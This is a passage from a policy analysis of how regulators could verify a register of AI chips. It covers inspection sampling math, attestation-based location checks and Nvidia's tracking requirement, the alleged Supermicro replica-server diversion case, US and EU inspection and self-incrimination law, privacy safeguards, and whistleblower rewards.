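Suppose the register lists N chips at a site and D of those entries are false. A randomly chosen entry is genuine with probability 1 − D/N. If the checks are independent, the probability that n of them all turn up genuine entries is (1 − D/N)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

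P ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)<sup>n</sup>

The formula is approximate because inspectors don't check the same chip twice, which slightly improves their odds. For a 95% chance, they need (1 − D/N)<sup>n</sup> to fall to 0.05, so

n ≈ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − D/N)

which is roughly three divided by the share of false entries. With 1,000 false entries in 100,000, n is 299. (The exact calculation gives 298.)

The number of checks needed depends on the share of entries that are false and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 10,000 false entries in a million also take 299 checks. Small diversions are therefore very hard to find by sampling. If a company with 100,000 H100s secretly moves 17 of them elsewhere, enough for a covered cluster under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to check about 16,000 chips for a 95% chance of noticing.

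So far the inspectors recognise every fake they look at. If they recognise only a fraction q, each check succeeds with probability qD/N, and the formula becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − qD/N)<sup>n</sup>

At q = 0.2, inspectors need about 1,500 checks for the same 1,000 false entries. If a check takes five minutes, that is 125 hours of work instead of 25. At q = 0, P is zero for every n, so inspectors would find no false entries even if they checked all 100,000 chips.

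Even 1,500 may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that each fake gives the inspector another independent chance of detection. Suppose that one inspector in five would recognise a certain kind of replica at once and the other four never would. The average q is still 0.2, but a visit by a single inspector has at most a 20% chance of finding a replica, however many chips that inspector checks. A different kind of test would help much more than a larger sample.

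Racks cause a similar problem, because someone who diverts chips usually takes whole servers or racks. If one chip in a rack is missing, its neighbours probably are too. This doesn't matter if inspectors pick each chip at random from the entire site, but it does if they reduce walking by checking every chip in a few racks. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 2,000 racks of 50, and the 1,000 false entries fill exactly 20 racks. Inspectors who check all 300 chips in six racks have only about a 6% chance of finding a false entry, because this amounts to six independent checks. If they instead check one chip in each of about 280 racks, they have a 95% chance. One chip per rack is enough only if each rack is entirely genuine or entirely false, so it is worth checking a second chip in some of them.

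### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate how reliably each method would detect cheating by state-linked buyers, by companies that buy through intermediaries, and by brokers set up to resell chips. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated actor could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

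| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive | Buyers can forge documents |
| Visits, announced or not | High | Invasive | Labour and travel |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup | Staged scenes and fake video |
| Video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged scenes and fake video |
| Short-notice return of chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register of serial numbers |
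| Timing a chip's signed reply | High | Not invasive | Works only once a chip is online |

The table has one row for visits because Avellar and Grunewald give announced and surprise visits the same rating, but the two are not equally good. An announced visit gives the company time to collect its papers and have the right staff present, but also time to arrange what the inspectors will see. A surprise visit removes most of that time, but it requires a legal right to enter, which is difficult to get in another country, and nobody on site may be able to open the racks. A reasonable compromise is to announce the date but choose which chips to inspect on arrival.

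Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for sites where another check has shown something odd. Video costs less, and fixed cameras have a long record in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For chips, each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate identifying it and would be in view of at least one other camera, which would film any tampering. A laser scanner could add a second record of movement around the racks.

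Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the inspector gives directions. The inspector might ask to see a particular rack or have the employee hold up a code. These requests guard against prerecorded video and video that AI generates in real time, but they do little against a convincing fake object in front of a real camera.

Alternatively, Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the holders 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine them and send them back. China is only a few hours by air from Malaysia or Singapore, so meeting the deadline doesn't prove much about where a chip was. The proposal would therefore also require holders to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip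 from somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, because the receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff.

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to cause owners little disruption. Staff at a US supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults, and they think requests would add only a small fraction to this. That is true if the regulator spreads a small sample across a whole country. If it wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry at each site where 1% of entries are false, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to send in 0.3% of them, two-thirds of the normal annual replacement rate. One with 5,000 chips would have to send in about 290, or nearly 6%. Some recent Nvidia systems also mount several chips on one board,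 so the owner may have to remove more than the requested chip.

### Timing a signed reply

The least intrusive check uses attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs, explains how it works. Nvidia gives each GPU a unique secret key, fused into the hardware, and a certificate that authenticates it. The GPU combines that key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate. If all the signatures are valid, the report came from a genuine Nvidia GPU, and the GPU's certificate shows which one.

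To find out where a GPU is, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends it a fresh random number. The GPU signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A GPU that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds over ordinary fibre is within 1,000 kilometres, an area that includes Singapore but no part of mainland China. A GPU in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, would need at least 37 milliseconds. A computer near the server could reply faster, but it couldn't sign the number because it doesn't have the GPU's key.

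A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. The GPU might be far away, the network might be busy, or someone might have delayed the answer to obscure the location. The regulator can count only fast replies as proof and treat repeated slow ones as a discrepancy. It is harder to guard against someone who makes a distant GPU look close. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so a system that converts typical delays into distances will underestimate how far away a GPU is if its owner has an unusually direct private line. Using the maximum speed of the signal avoids most of that error, but GPUs whose locations were reported truthfully can then pass only if there is a landmark server nearby. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. Someone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

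Their "high" rating therefore looks generous. By their own definition, a method with that rating should work against well-resourced, state-linked buyers, who are the most likely to be able to afford private lines or break into a server. But timing checks are cheap. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers, and even the higher annual figure would buy only about 300 AI chips. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. At that cost, a regulator could check every connected chip daily and send inspectors to the few that fail, which is roughly how Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods.

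Timing identifies a chip's country more reliably than its address. Two data centres in the same city are a fraction of a millisecond apart, and the time a GPU takes to sign its reply can vary by more than that. A company could therefore move chips across town without the regulator noticing. The method also cannot locate chips that are still in boxes. The regulator could require every chip to reply for the first time within, say, 60 days of delivery. A chip that had not replied by then would also count as a discrepancy, though the cause might only be a delay in building the data centre.

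### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia has begun to require some of this from its customers. At the start of November 2026, it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence software if they want to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Partners get preferential access to chips, which gives companies a reason to enrol. Nvidia announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November, a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from House committees about diverted chips.

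Fleet Intelligence, mainly a tool for managing data centres, uses communication delays to estimate which country a chip is in. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also continue its post-shipment checks at customers' sites.

A regulator would need to know who receives the location data. Infobae reported in early November that by default the software did not require operators to share it with Nvidia or the US government, and that Nvidia expected regulators to ask users directly. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the later requirement lets Nvidia verify locations, but under Nvidia's own wording, quoted by Business Standard, customers verify them. If operators only have to produce a report when BIS asks, a dishonest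 operator has time to prepare a false one. BIS would be safer if it received each chip's signed reply directly. TechRadar adds that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that ignores it. The obvious sanction is to stop selling to that company, which would cost Nvidia revenue.

The requirement also leaves out US companies, buyers that use chips themselves instead of renting them out, and other manufacturers' chips. Even if every GPU enrolled so far counted as two or three H100-equivalents, they would make up only one or two per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

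Bloomberg recently found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Fleet Intelligence might have located the servers if the customer was a neocloud that had installed them and switched the software on. If they went on to China still boxed, the software would have had nothing to measure, and only a missed deadline for its first reply would have raised an alarm.

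### The Supermicro case

A criminal case provides the fullest test of inspection so far, though prosecutors have yet to prove much of it. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors value everything the company bought in 2024 and 2025 at $2.5 billion. They give a figure for the diverted part only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China.

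As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases for data-centre space. When the company audited the stock in August 2025, the auditors allegedly inspected thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse while the real servers were already in China.

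The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas again in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came for a post-shipment verification. Sun helped set up the replicas and made false statements to the officer, according to The Indian Express's account of the indictment. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether the officer was deceived.

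On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The plea does not prove the case against the other two. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), published after Sun's plea, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and still denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

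The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, so there is no verdict yet. It did so after Liaw's lawyer told it about a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

Supermicro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. Gerut also reports that an internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. If the dates in the court records are right, the scheme was already under way by then. Eleven is a very small sample. If one transaction in 20 had been part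 of the scheme, reviewers who picked at random and recognised every bad transaction would have had only a 43% chance of finding any.

### Which checks would have exposed the replicas

If the allegations are true, auditors who counted boxes and read serial numbers had almost no chance of detecting the replicas, because the labels were meant to match the paperwork. In the formula, q was close to zero, so a sample of 3,000 would have been little better than one of 300. A video walkthrough would have shown the same boxes and labels.

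The replica servers did not work, so an inspector who picked a few at random and had them connected to power would have discovered the deception within minutes. Avellar and Grunewald now advise inspectors to test whether equipment runs and to check labels for tampering. They also suggest reading serial numbers as a quick first screen, then confirming some of the results by attestation from a powered-on chip. If a warehouse lacks enough electricity for large AI servers, inspectors could seal a few and take them to a nearby data centre.

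A request to return particular chips would probably also have worked if the staff who received them had tested them, because the real chips were allegedly in China and a replica cannot sign anything. Timed replies would not have helped by themselves, because chips in a warehouse are offline whether they are genuine or not. If there had been a deadline for the first reply, thousands of chips from one buyer that had not replied would have stood out within months.

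A surprise visit would have left less time to prepare, but the replicas were allegedly in use from August to December, so inspectors might only have found them sitting in the warehouse. Asking why the servers were there would have been more useful, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that has bought $2.5 billion worth normally wants to run them. The inspectors could also have phoned the landlords named in the leases, or asked the electricity supplier whether the sites had enough power.

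Inspectors also need to know who they are dealing with. Avellar and Grunewald want the company to name its representatives in advance, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor is more worrying. An auditor who wants the company to pass has a q of zero whatever equipment they use, so neither the company nor its sales staff should choose the auditor.

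All this suggests that a visit deserves its "high" rating only if the inspectors test whether the chips work. Both alleged stagings took place at announced or expected inspections, and checking only the labels is hardly better than the document check that Avellar and Grunewald rate "low".

### If someone can forge the signatures

Attestation would have exposed the replicas because nobody can produce a GPU's signature without its secret key. This protection depends on mathematics that may be less secure than people thought. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but the US National Security Agency had called such discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect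 sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

Nobody outside a small group can tell yet whether chip attestation is affected. The weaknesses might affect only message encryption, or make an attack easier but still impractical. However, the companies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics. These standards replace existing methods for both key exchange and signing, so the signatures in today's chips could be among the weak ones.

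If they are, and an attack becomes practical, the damage would depend on which key the attacker recovered. An attacker with one GPU's key could use a computer in Malaysia to sign on behalf of a GPU in China, and the replies would arrive on time. A key that Nvidia uses to sign certificates would let the attacker create valid certificates for GPUs that do not exist. False entries would then pass the check that inspectors trust most.

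Chips already in use could be difficult to fix because their identity keys are fused into the hardware. A firmware update might give each GPU a second, post-quantum key, signed with the old one. The update would have to happen before anyone could forge the old key's signatures, and it is unclear whether current chips could support it.

The register could provide some protection. If manufacturers recorded each GPU's public key (used to check its signatures) when they made it, a GPU with an invented certificate would not match any entry. A copied key is harder to spot, but if two machines in different places answered with the same identity, the regulator would have a discrepancy to investigate. Inspectors on site can also give a server a demanding calculation and time it. An empty case could not complete the calculation and a cheaper card would take noticeably longer, although the result doesn't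 show which GPU did the work.

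## Investigating a discrepancy

A check may show that chips are missing from a rack or that two machines have reported the same identity, but it rarely shows why. To find out, the regulator needs powers to question people and examine documents as well as inspect hardware. Avellar and Grunewald see their inspection methods as a way to detect violations, not to enforce the rules, and want an investigation whenever a check gives reason for suspicion.

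### When an inspection becomes an investigation

Inspectors choose sites by schedule or at random, which gives companies some protection against harassment. Investigations lack this protection, since officials pick a company because of a particular discrepancy. Officials should therefore have to record their reasons and limit their demands to what could explain the discrepancy.

An inspection has to become an investigation when the inspectors can't explain a discrepancy from the records they have. Most investigations should be short. Many discrepancies will be paperwork errors, as in the US system for tracking radioactive sources, and a regulator that sent investigators after every mismatch would soon run out of staff. It can begin with a letter that sets a deadline, and go further if the deadline passes without a reply or another record contradicts the answer. If a document looks forged,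 the regulator should skip the letter because it would warn the forger.

Stricter rules apply when officials begin to suspect a crime. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), fire investigators searched a burnt house in Detroit without a warrant, found signs of arson in the basement and then searched upstairs. Under the Supreme Court's lead opinion, they could have looked for the cause of the fire with an administrative warrant, which is relatively easy to get. But they needed a criminal warrant to look for evidence of a crime, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one.

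Chip inspectors who find empty racks can therefore finish their count and report what they saw, but they can't use the same visit to search the sales manager's desk.

### Following 250 missing chips

The data centre in the inventory example should have held 46,700 chips but was 250 short. Suppose that it belongs to an American cloud company, that the missing chips are H100s, and that the export rules are those in force since November 2026.

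The regulator sends a correction notice listing the 250 serial numbers and gives the company ten working days to correct or explain the entries. The company discovers that it returned 90 faulty chips to Nvidia without recording the return, and Nvidia confirms this. The company says it sold the other 160, in 20 servers, to a reseller in Texas, but the reseller never confirmed the sale.

The regulator now orders both companies to preserve their records. Door logs, camera footage and messages may matter as much as invoices, and many systems overwrite them within weeks. Such an order places little burden on an honest company, so the regulator should be able to issue it on weak evidence.

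The regulator then demands the sales and shipping documents, including those of the trucking company, which has less reason to lie. The invoice gives a delivery address in Houston, but according to the trucking company's records, the servers went to a freight forwarder next to an airport.

Investigators interview the staff separately, before they can compare stories. A loading dock worker remembers the sales manager changing the address by phone. The manager hires a lawyer and declines to answer questions. Officials now suspect a particular person of a crime, so they should bring in prosecutors and stop relying on their inspection powers.

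Based on the trucking records and the dock worker's account, a judge issues a warrant to search the forwarder's warehouse. Agents find six of the servers, with 48 chips in total, and an air waybill showing that the other 14 servers left for Malaysia nine days earlier. They seize the six servers. Anyone who claims to own them needs a quick way to object in court, because an innocent buyer may have paid for them and the chips lose value while they are held as evidence.

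To find the last 112 chips, the regulator asks the Malaysian authorities for the import declaration and a visit to the delivery address. If they reply that the servers were flown on to Hong Kong a day later, the search may well end there. The regulator can then close 90 entries, correct 48 and mark 112 as diverted, without knowing who has those 112 chips.

### What BIS could do in the same case

BIS already has most of these powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, but they exist to enforce export controls.

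| Step | What BIS can do now | Gap for a chip register |
|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | Send a warning letter; exporters must correct their filings and report changed facts | No duty to correct a count of chips held |
| Order to preserve records | Ask for a record, after which the holder needs official permission to destroy it | No ordinary duty to keep inventory logs, so there may be nothing to preserve |
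| Demand for documents | Require records and issue subpoenas, which a court can enforce | Needs a connection to export controls |
| Interviews | Compel people to testify under oath | Needs the same connection |
| Entry and search | Search controlled goods and vehicles suspected of carrying illegal exports; carry out search warrants | No routine inspections of chips held at home |
| Seizure | Detain or seize goods in export cases; temporarily bar a company from exporting | No clear power over undeclared chips that stay in the country |
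| Requests abroad | Check goods after shipment and ask foreign authorities for help | Depends on the host country |

BIS uses these powers often. In fiscal year 2025, it issued 455 warning letters, detained goods 705 times, seized them 232 times and carried out 1,786 post-shipment verifications, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

In the invented case, BIS would have been in its weakest position at the start. Before the trucking records pointed to an airport, the only known fact was that a US company had fewer chips in the United States than expected, which is not an export offence. The company might not even have had an inventory log to compare with the racks. BIS had required such a log only under the 2024 programme for foreign data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule abolished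 that programme, which presumably ended the requirement too. A chip-register law would have to establish a separate duty to keep an accurate inventory and let the regulator issue subpoenas to enforce it.

The flight to Malaysia would have put the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in a much stronger position. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless they are for a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and meets certain reporting requirements. If the buyer was not such a company and nobody had a licence, BIS could investigate the shipment without proving that the chips went on to China.

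A report at the time of the sale might have revealed the problem earlier. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) proposes that companies notify BIS when controlled chips move or change owners abroad. The proposal applies to more than 100 items and sets a deadline of a month after the transaction begins, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. The 112 chips seem to qualify, but the proposal counts items in an export category that includes whole computers, so 14 servers might count as 14 items. Counting the chips inside each server would close this loophole.

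Outside the United States, BIS has legal authority over far more chips than it can inspect. American export law still applies to a chip after a foreign company resells it, but tracing the chip may require that company's records and a visit to its premises. Avellar and Grunewald consider this impractical without formal cooperation between governments. Grunewald and Fist write that in China, local law and an agreement with the United States reportedly limit what BIS can investigate.

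The November rule gets around part of this problem by putting pressure on the seller. Exporters must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, Holland & Knight explain, the law presumes that the exporter knew the chips were for a restricted use. A data centre that keeps its customers secret therefore risks losing its supply. However, the restriction applies only to data centres that give Chinese companies and certain others more computing power than about 760 H100s provide, and a smuggler with 112 chips would not ask for permission whatever the threshold.

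Foreign inquiries also take time. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 for a bill that would allow ten years to bring export-control cases, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The general limit is five years, which is also how long exporters must keep their records. If Congress extends the time limit but not the record-keeping period, investigators could open a case in the eighth year and find that the companies had lawfully destroyed the shipping documents.

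### Entering without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace-safety agency had selected an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho for inspection, and the owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner but made such warrants easy to get. The agency doesn't need evidence against the particular business, only a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria.

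A regulator that wants to enter data centres without even that kind of warrant could argue as follows:

1. Inspectors may enter a closely regulated business without a warrant if the inspections serve a substantial government interest, if requiring a warrant would defeat their purpose, and if the law limits when inspectors may come and what they may examine.
2. Holding a large number of AI chips is a closely regulated business.
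3. The chip-register law meets the conditions in the first premise.
4. Inspectors may therefore enter large data centres without a warrant.

The first premise comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited a junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for the "police book", the list of cars and parts in stock that the law required the owner to keep. The owner had no book, so the officers checked the yard and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search, partly because stolen parts move quickly and surprise visits were necessary to find them.

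Chips can also be moved quickly, and lawmakers could write the third premise into the statute by limiting inspections to business hours, racks and inventory records.

The second premise is the doubtful one. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public, even though hotels needed licences and had to keep a register of guests. A duty to keep a register therefore does not by itself make an industry closely regulated. Data centres are also a recent industry, and nobody needs a federal licence just to own AI chips.

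The industry's newness is the less serious problem. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court pointed out that if only long-regulated industries qualified, nuclear power might never have qualified. The more serious problem is that the government would have to show that large clusters are dangerous in a way that hotels are not. It would have a fair case if Congress had banned certain training runs as a threat to the public, as the MIRI draft would require, and licensed the sites capable of them. Its case would be much weaker if the register were kept mainly for export control or statistics.

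*Patel* also limits demands for records. Los Angeles had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show police its guest register. The Court objected that hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. Police who feared that someone would alter the register could guard it until the hearing. A chip regulator could likewise copy an inventory database and seal the copy while a judge considers the company's objection.

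Relying on warrantless inspections for a chip register would be a needless risk, since administrative warrants are so easy to get. A judge can issue one without notifying the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise, and a random draw of sites is the sort of neutral plan that can justify a warrant under *Barlow's*. Getting the warrant would take the regulator a few hours, and the evidence would be more likely to survive a challenge in court.

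### Registration and self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court applied it to a federal register of dangerous firearms, such as machine guns and sawn-off shotguns. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The government may not force people to give it information that creates a real risk of their own conviction.
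2. Registering a weapon tells the government who has it.
3. The duty to register fell mainly on people who had made or acquired their weapons illegally, because most lawful owners were exempt.

Registering amounted to a confession for those people, so the Court held that properly claiming the privilege was a full defence to a charge of possessing an unregistered weapon.

Congress rewrote the law the same year. Makers, importers and sellers now had to register each weapon, so an illegal buyer no longer had to report their own purchase. Congress also barred prosecutors from using information from individuals' registrations as evidence of offences committed before or at the time of filing, except to prosecute lying on the form. The Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

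The third premise mostly doesn't hold for chips, because a register would cover all large holders and nearly all of them have their chips lawfully. It might still be true of an individual who holds smuggled chips, or who registers a year late and so admits to a year of non-compliance. The changes made after *Haynes* suit these cases well. Manufacturers can register chips at the factory, as the 2024 proposal already provides, and the law can bar prosecutors from using an individual's late registration to prove the earlier failure.

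In the United States, companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, which the Supreme Court has treated as a personal right since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court required the sole shareholder of two companies to hand over their records even though doing so would incriminate him. However, prosecutors could not tell the jury that he personally had produced them.

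In the missing-chips case, the cloud company must therefore hand over the sales manager's work emails, but the manager can still refuse to answer questions about them. The privilege against self-incrimination should be a small obstacle for a chip regulator, since few people own 17 H100s in their own name.

### How the EU handles similar searches

European competition law gives companies less protection against inspections and more during questioning. When the European Commission suspects a cartel, it can order an inspection of a company's offices without first going to a judge. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, and the national authorities must help the Commission's officials get in. Some countries require a judge to approve that help, and the Commission always needs a judge's approval to search a private home.

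The EU's Court of Justice accepted this system in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) because companies can challenge an inspection afterwards, but it annulled two follow-up inspections of the German railway company. Before the first visit, the Commission had told its staff about a separate suspicion that the inspection order didn't mention, and the staff then found documents about it. Officials may use evidence they come across by chance, but they may not use an order issued for one matter to search for evidence of another. A chip regulator could adopt the same rule, which is close to the one in *Clifford*.

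Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a company must supply facts and existing documents but need not answer questions that would make it admit an infringement. A European counterpart of the invented cloud company would have to state how many servers left in a given month and where the truck took them. It could refuse to say whether it had agreed to evade export controls, a right that an American company does not have.

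The Commission can work this way partly because competition fines are not formally criminal penalties. A chip regulator in Europe would need more safeguards once it began building a case for prosecutors.

### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

Critics can object that a chip register would expose customers, competitors' plans, or the public to the state. Each objection calls for different safeguards.

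Customer privacy is the narrowest problem, because investigators looking for chips rarely need to know what the chips are computing. They need serial numbers, contracts and delivery papers. The law can limit investigators to these records and require a separate warrant for anything stored on the machines. These protections have to be in the law itself because, since *United States v. Miller* (1976), a case about bank records, Americans have generally had little Fourth Amendment protection for business records that another company keeps about them. If the regulator asks a cloud company who rents a cluster, the renter may never find out, and so may have no chance to object.

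Trade secrets are a bigger concern for the companies. The number of chips at a site, the way they are connected and the date of the next delivery would help a competitor guess when a new model is coming. Export law already protects similar information. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the government doesn't publish the details that exporters file for each shipment, for commercial and national-security reasons. The Export Control Reform Act also restricts what officials may disclose about licences. A similar rule for chips would conflict with the 2024 proposal to publish the register by default. The regulator could publish totals by company and country while keeping serial numbers, floor plans and investigation files confidential. Outsiders would then catch fewer false entries, although they could hardly have checked serial numbers inside another company's data centre anyway.

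State surveillance is harder to guard against, because the danger comes from the people who hold the powers. A government could repeatedly send investigators to a company that had criticised it, or demand customer lists to find out which newspapers and opposition groups rent computing power. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court similarly feared that police could use unreviewed checks to harass hotel owners and their guests. Review by a judge before a company has to comply helps prevent such abuse. So would a log of every official who opens a renter's entry, a ban on using the register for unrelated inquiries, and yearly figures on how many demands the regulator makes and how many the courts reject.

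These safeguards work only if courts and auditors are independent enough to enforce them. Where they are not, it is sensible to collect less information. A high threshold for registration would keep most universities, small businesses and private individuals out of the register.

### Paying whistleblowers

In the invented case, the investigation depended on a dock worker's memory. Such workers often know of a diversion months before any count reveals it, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. Under the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, BIS would pay them for reporting.

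An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the amount collected. In July 2025 BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, for exports to restricted Chinese buyers. If a tip had started that case, the reward would have been $9.5 million to $28.5 million.

Foreigners could claim rewards too, which matters because much of the diversion happens at warehouses and front companies in Asia. Informants could report anonymously at first, through a lawyer if they wished, though BIS could require a name before paying. An employer who fired an informant in retaliation would have to reinstate them with double back pay.

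BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would then have to update the informant at least every 90 days. (*Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, a press release from Senator Mike Rounds' office, says every 30 days, but the text that passed has 90.) Sixty days is a long time when servers can cross an ocean overnight, so a chip regulator should order records preserved within a day or two of a plausible tip and judge its credibility afterwards.

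The bill makes it harder for compliance staff and internal auditors to claim a reward for reporting what they learn at work. They qualify if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that significant financial harm is likely, or if 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally. This gives companies a chance to fix their own mistakes, but it also discourages some of the best-placed witnesses, such as the compliance staff in the Supermicro case, from going to BIS early.

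Paying for tips may also attract false or exaggerated ones, and BIS would need staff to sort through them. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026), from a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so stands to gain from the bill, acknowledges these concerns but considers the safeguards sufficient. To earn a reward, informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and BIS could bar people who repeatedly send in reports that aren't credible.

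The bill is modelled on the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. Grunewald and Fist credit that programme with helping to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. The wide range suggests that it is hard to tell what the authorities would have found without the tips. Securities cases also tend to involve companies with money to pay. A shell company that forwards servers to China may have no money left by the time BIS fines it, which would make an informant's 30% share worthless. The bill's opening provisions also offer rewards for information that leads the government to confiscate property, but its detailed award rules mention only fines. This is a serious flaw for chip smuggling cases, because the seized chips may be the only asset left.

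Grunewald and Fist would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf in return for a share of the penalty. According to Export Compliance Daily, such suits made up about 70% of cases in 2022 under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The Senate bill does not include them. These lawsuits would work poorly for a chip register, because a competitor could sue over a clerical error and use the case to demand confidential inventory records.

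As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, before the Senate vote. According to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House held the Senate's version at its desk after that vote, and it was still pending there in June. The bill is not among the three chip bills that Eastland names as cleared by congressional leaders for the final defence package. Unless it passes in some other form before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

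Some informants can already use other federal reward schemes. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists a Justice Department pilot for reports of corporate crime and a Treasury programme that covers sanctions. Neither was built for export-control cases. The law firm behind whistleblower.law warns that informants in such cases may have no dedicated programme that guarantees a reward.

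A chip register would need its own reward scheme even if Congress passed the bill, because the bill's rewards depend on a violation of export law. A technician who reported 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse in Nevada would get nothing unless somebody had tried to export them. Many failures to register would also bring small fines or none, so a percentage of the fine would be a poor incentive. The regulator could instead pay a fixed sum for each undeclared chip it finds through a tip. At $500 a chip, the technician would receive $2.5 million, a small fraction of what the chips are worth.

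## Offences and penalties for misreporting
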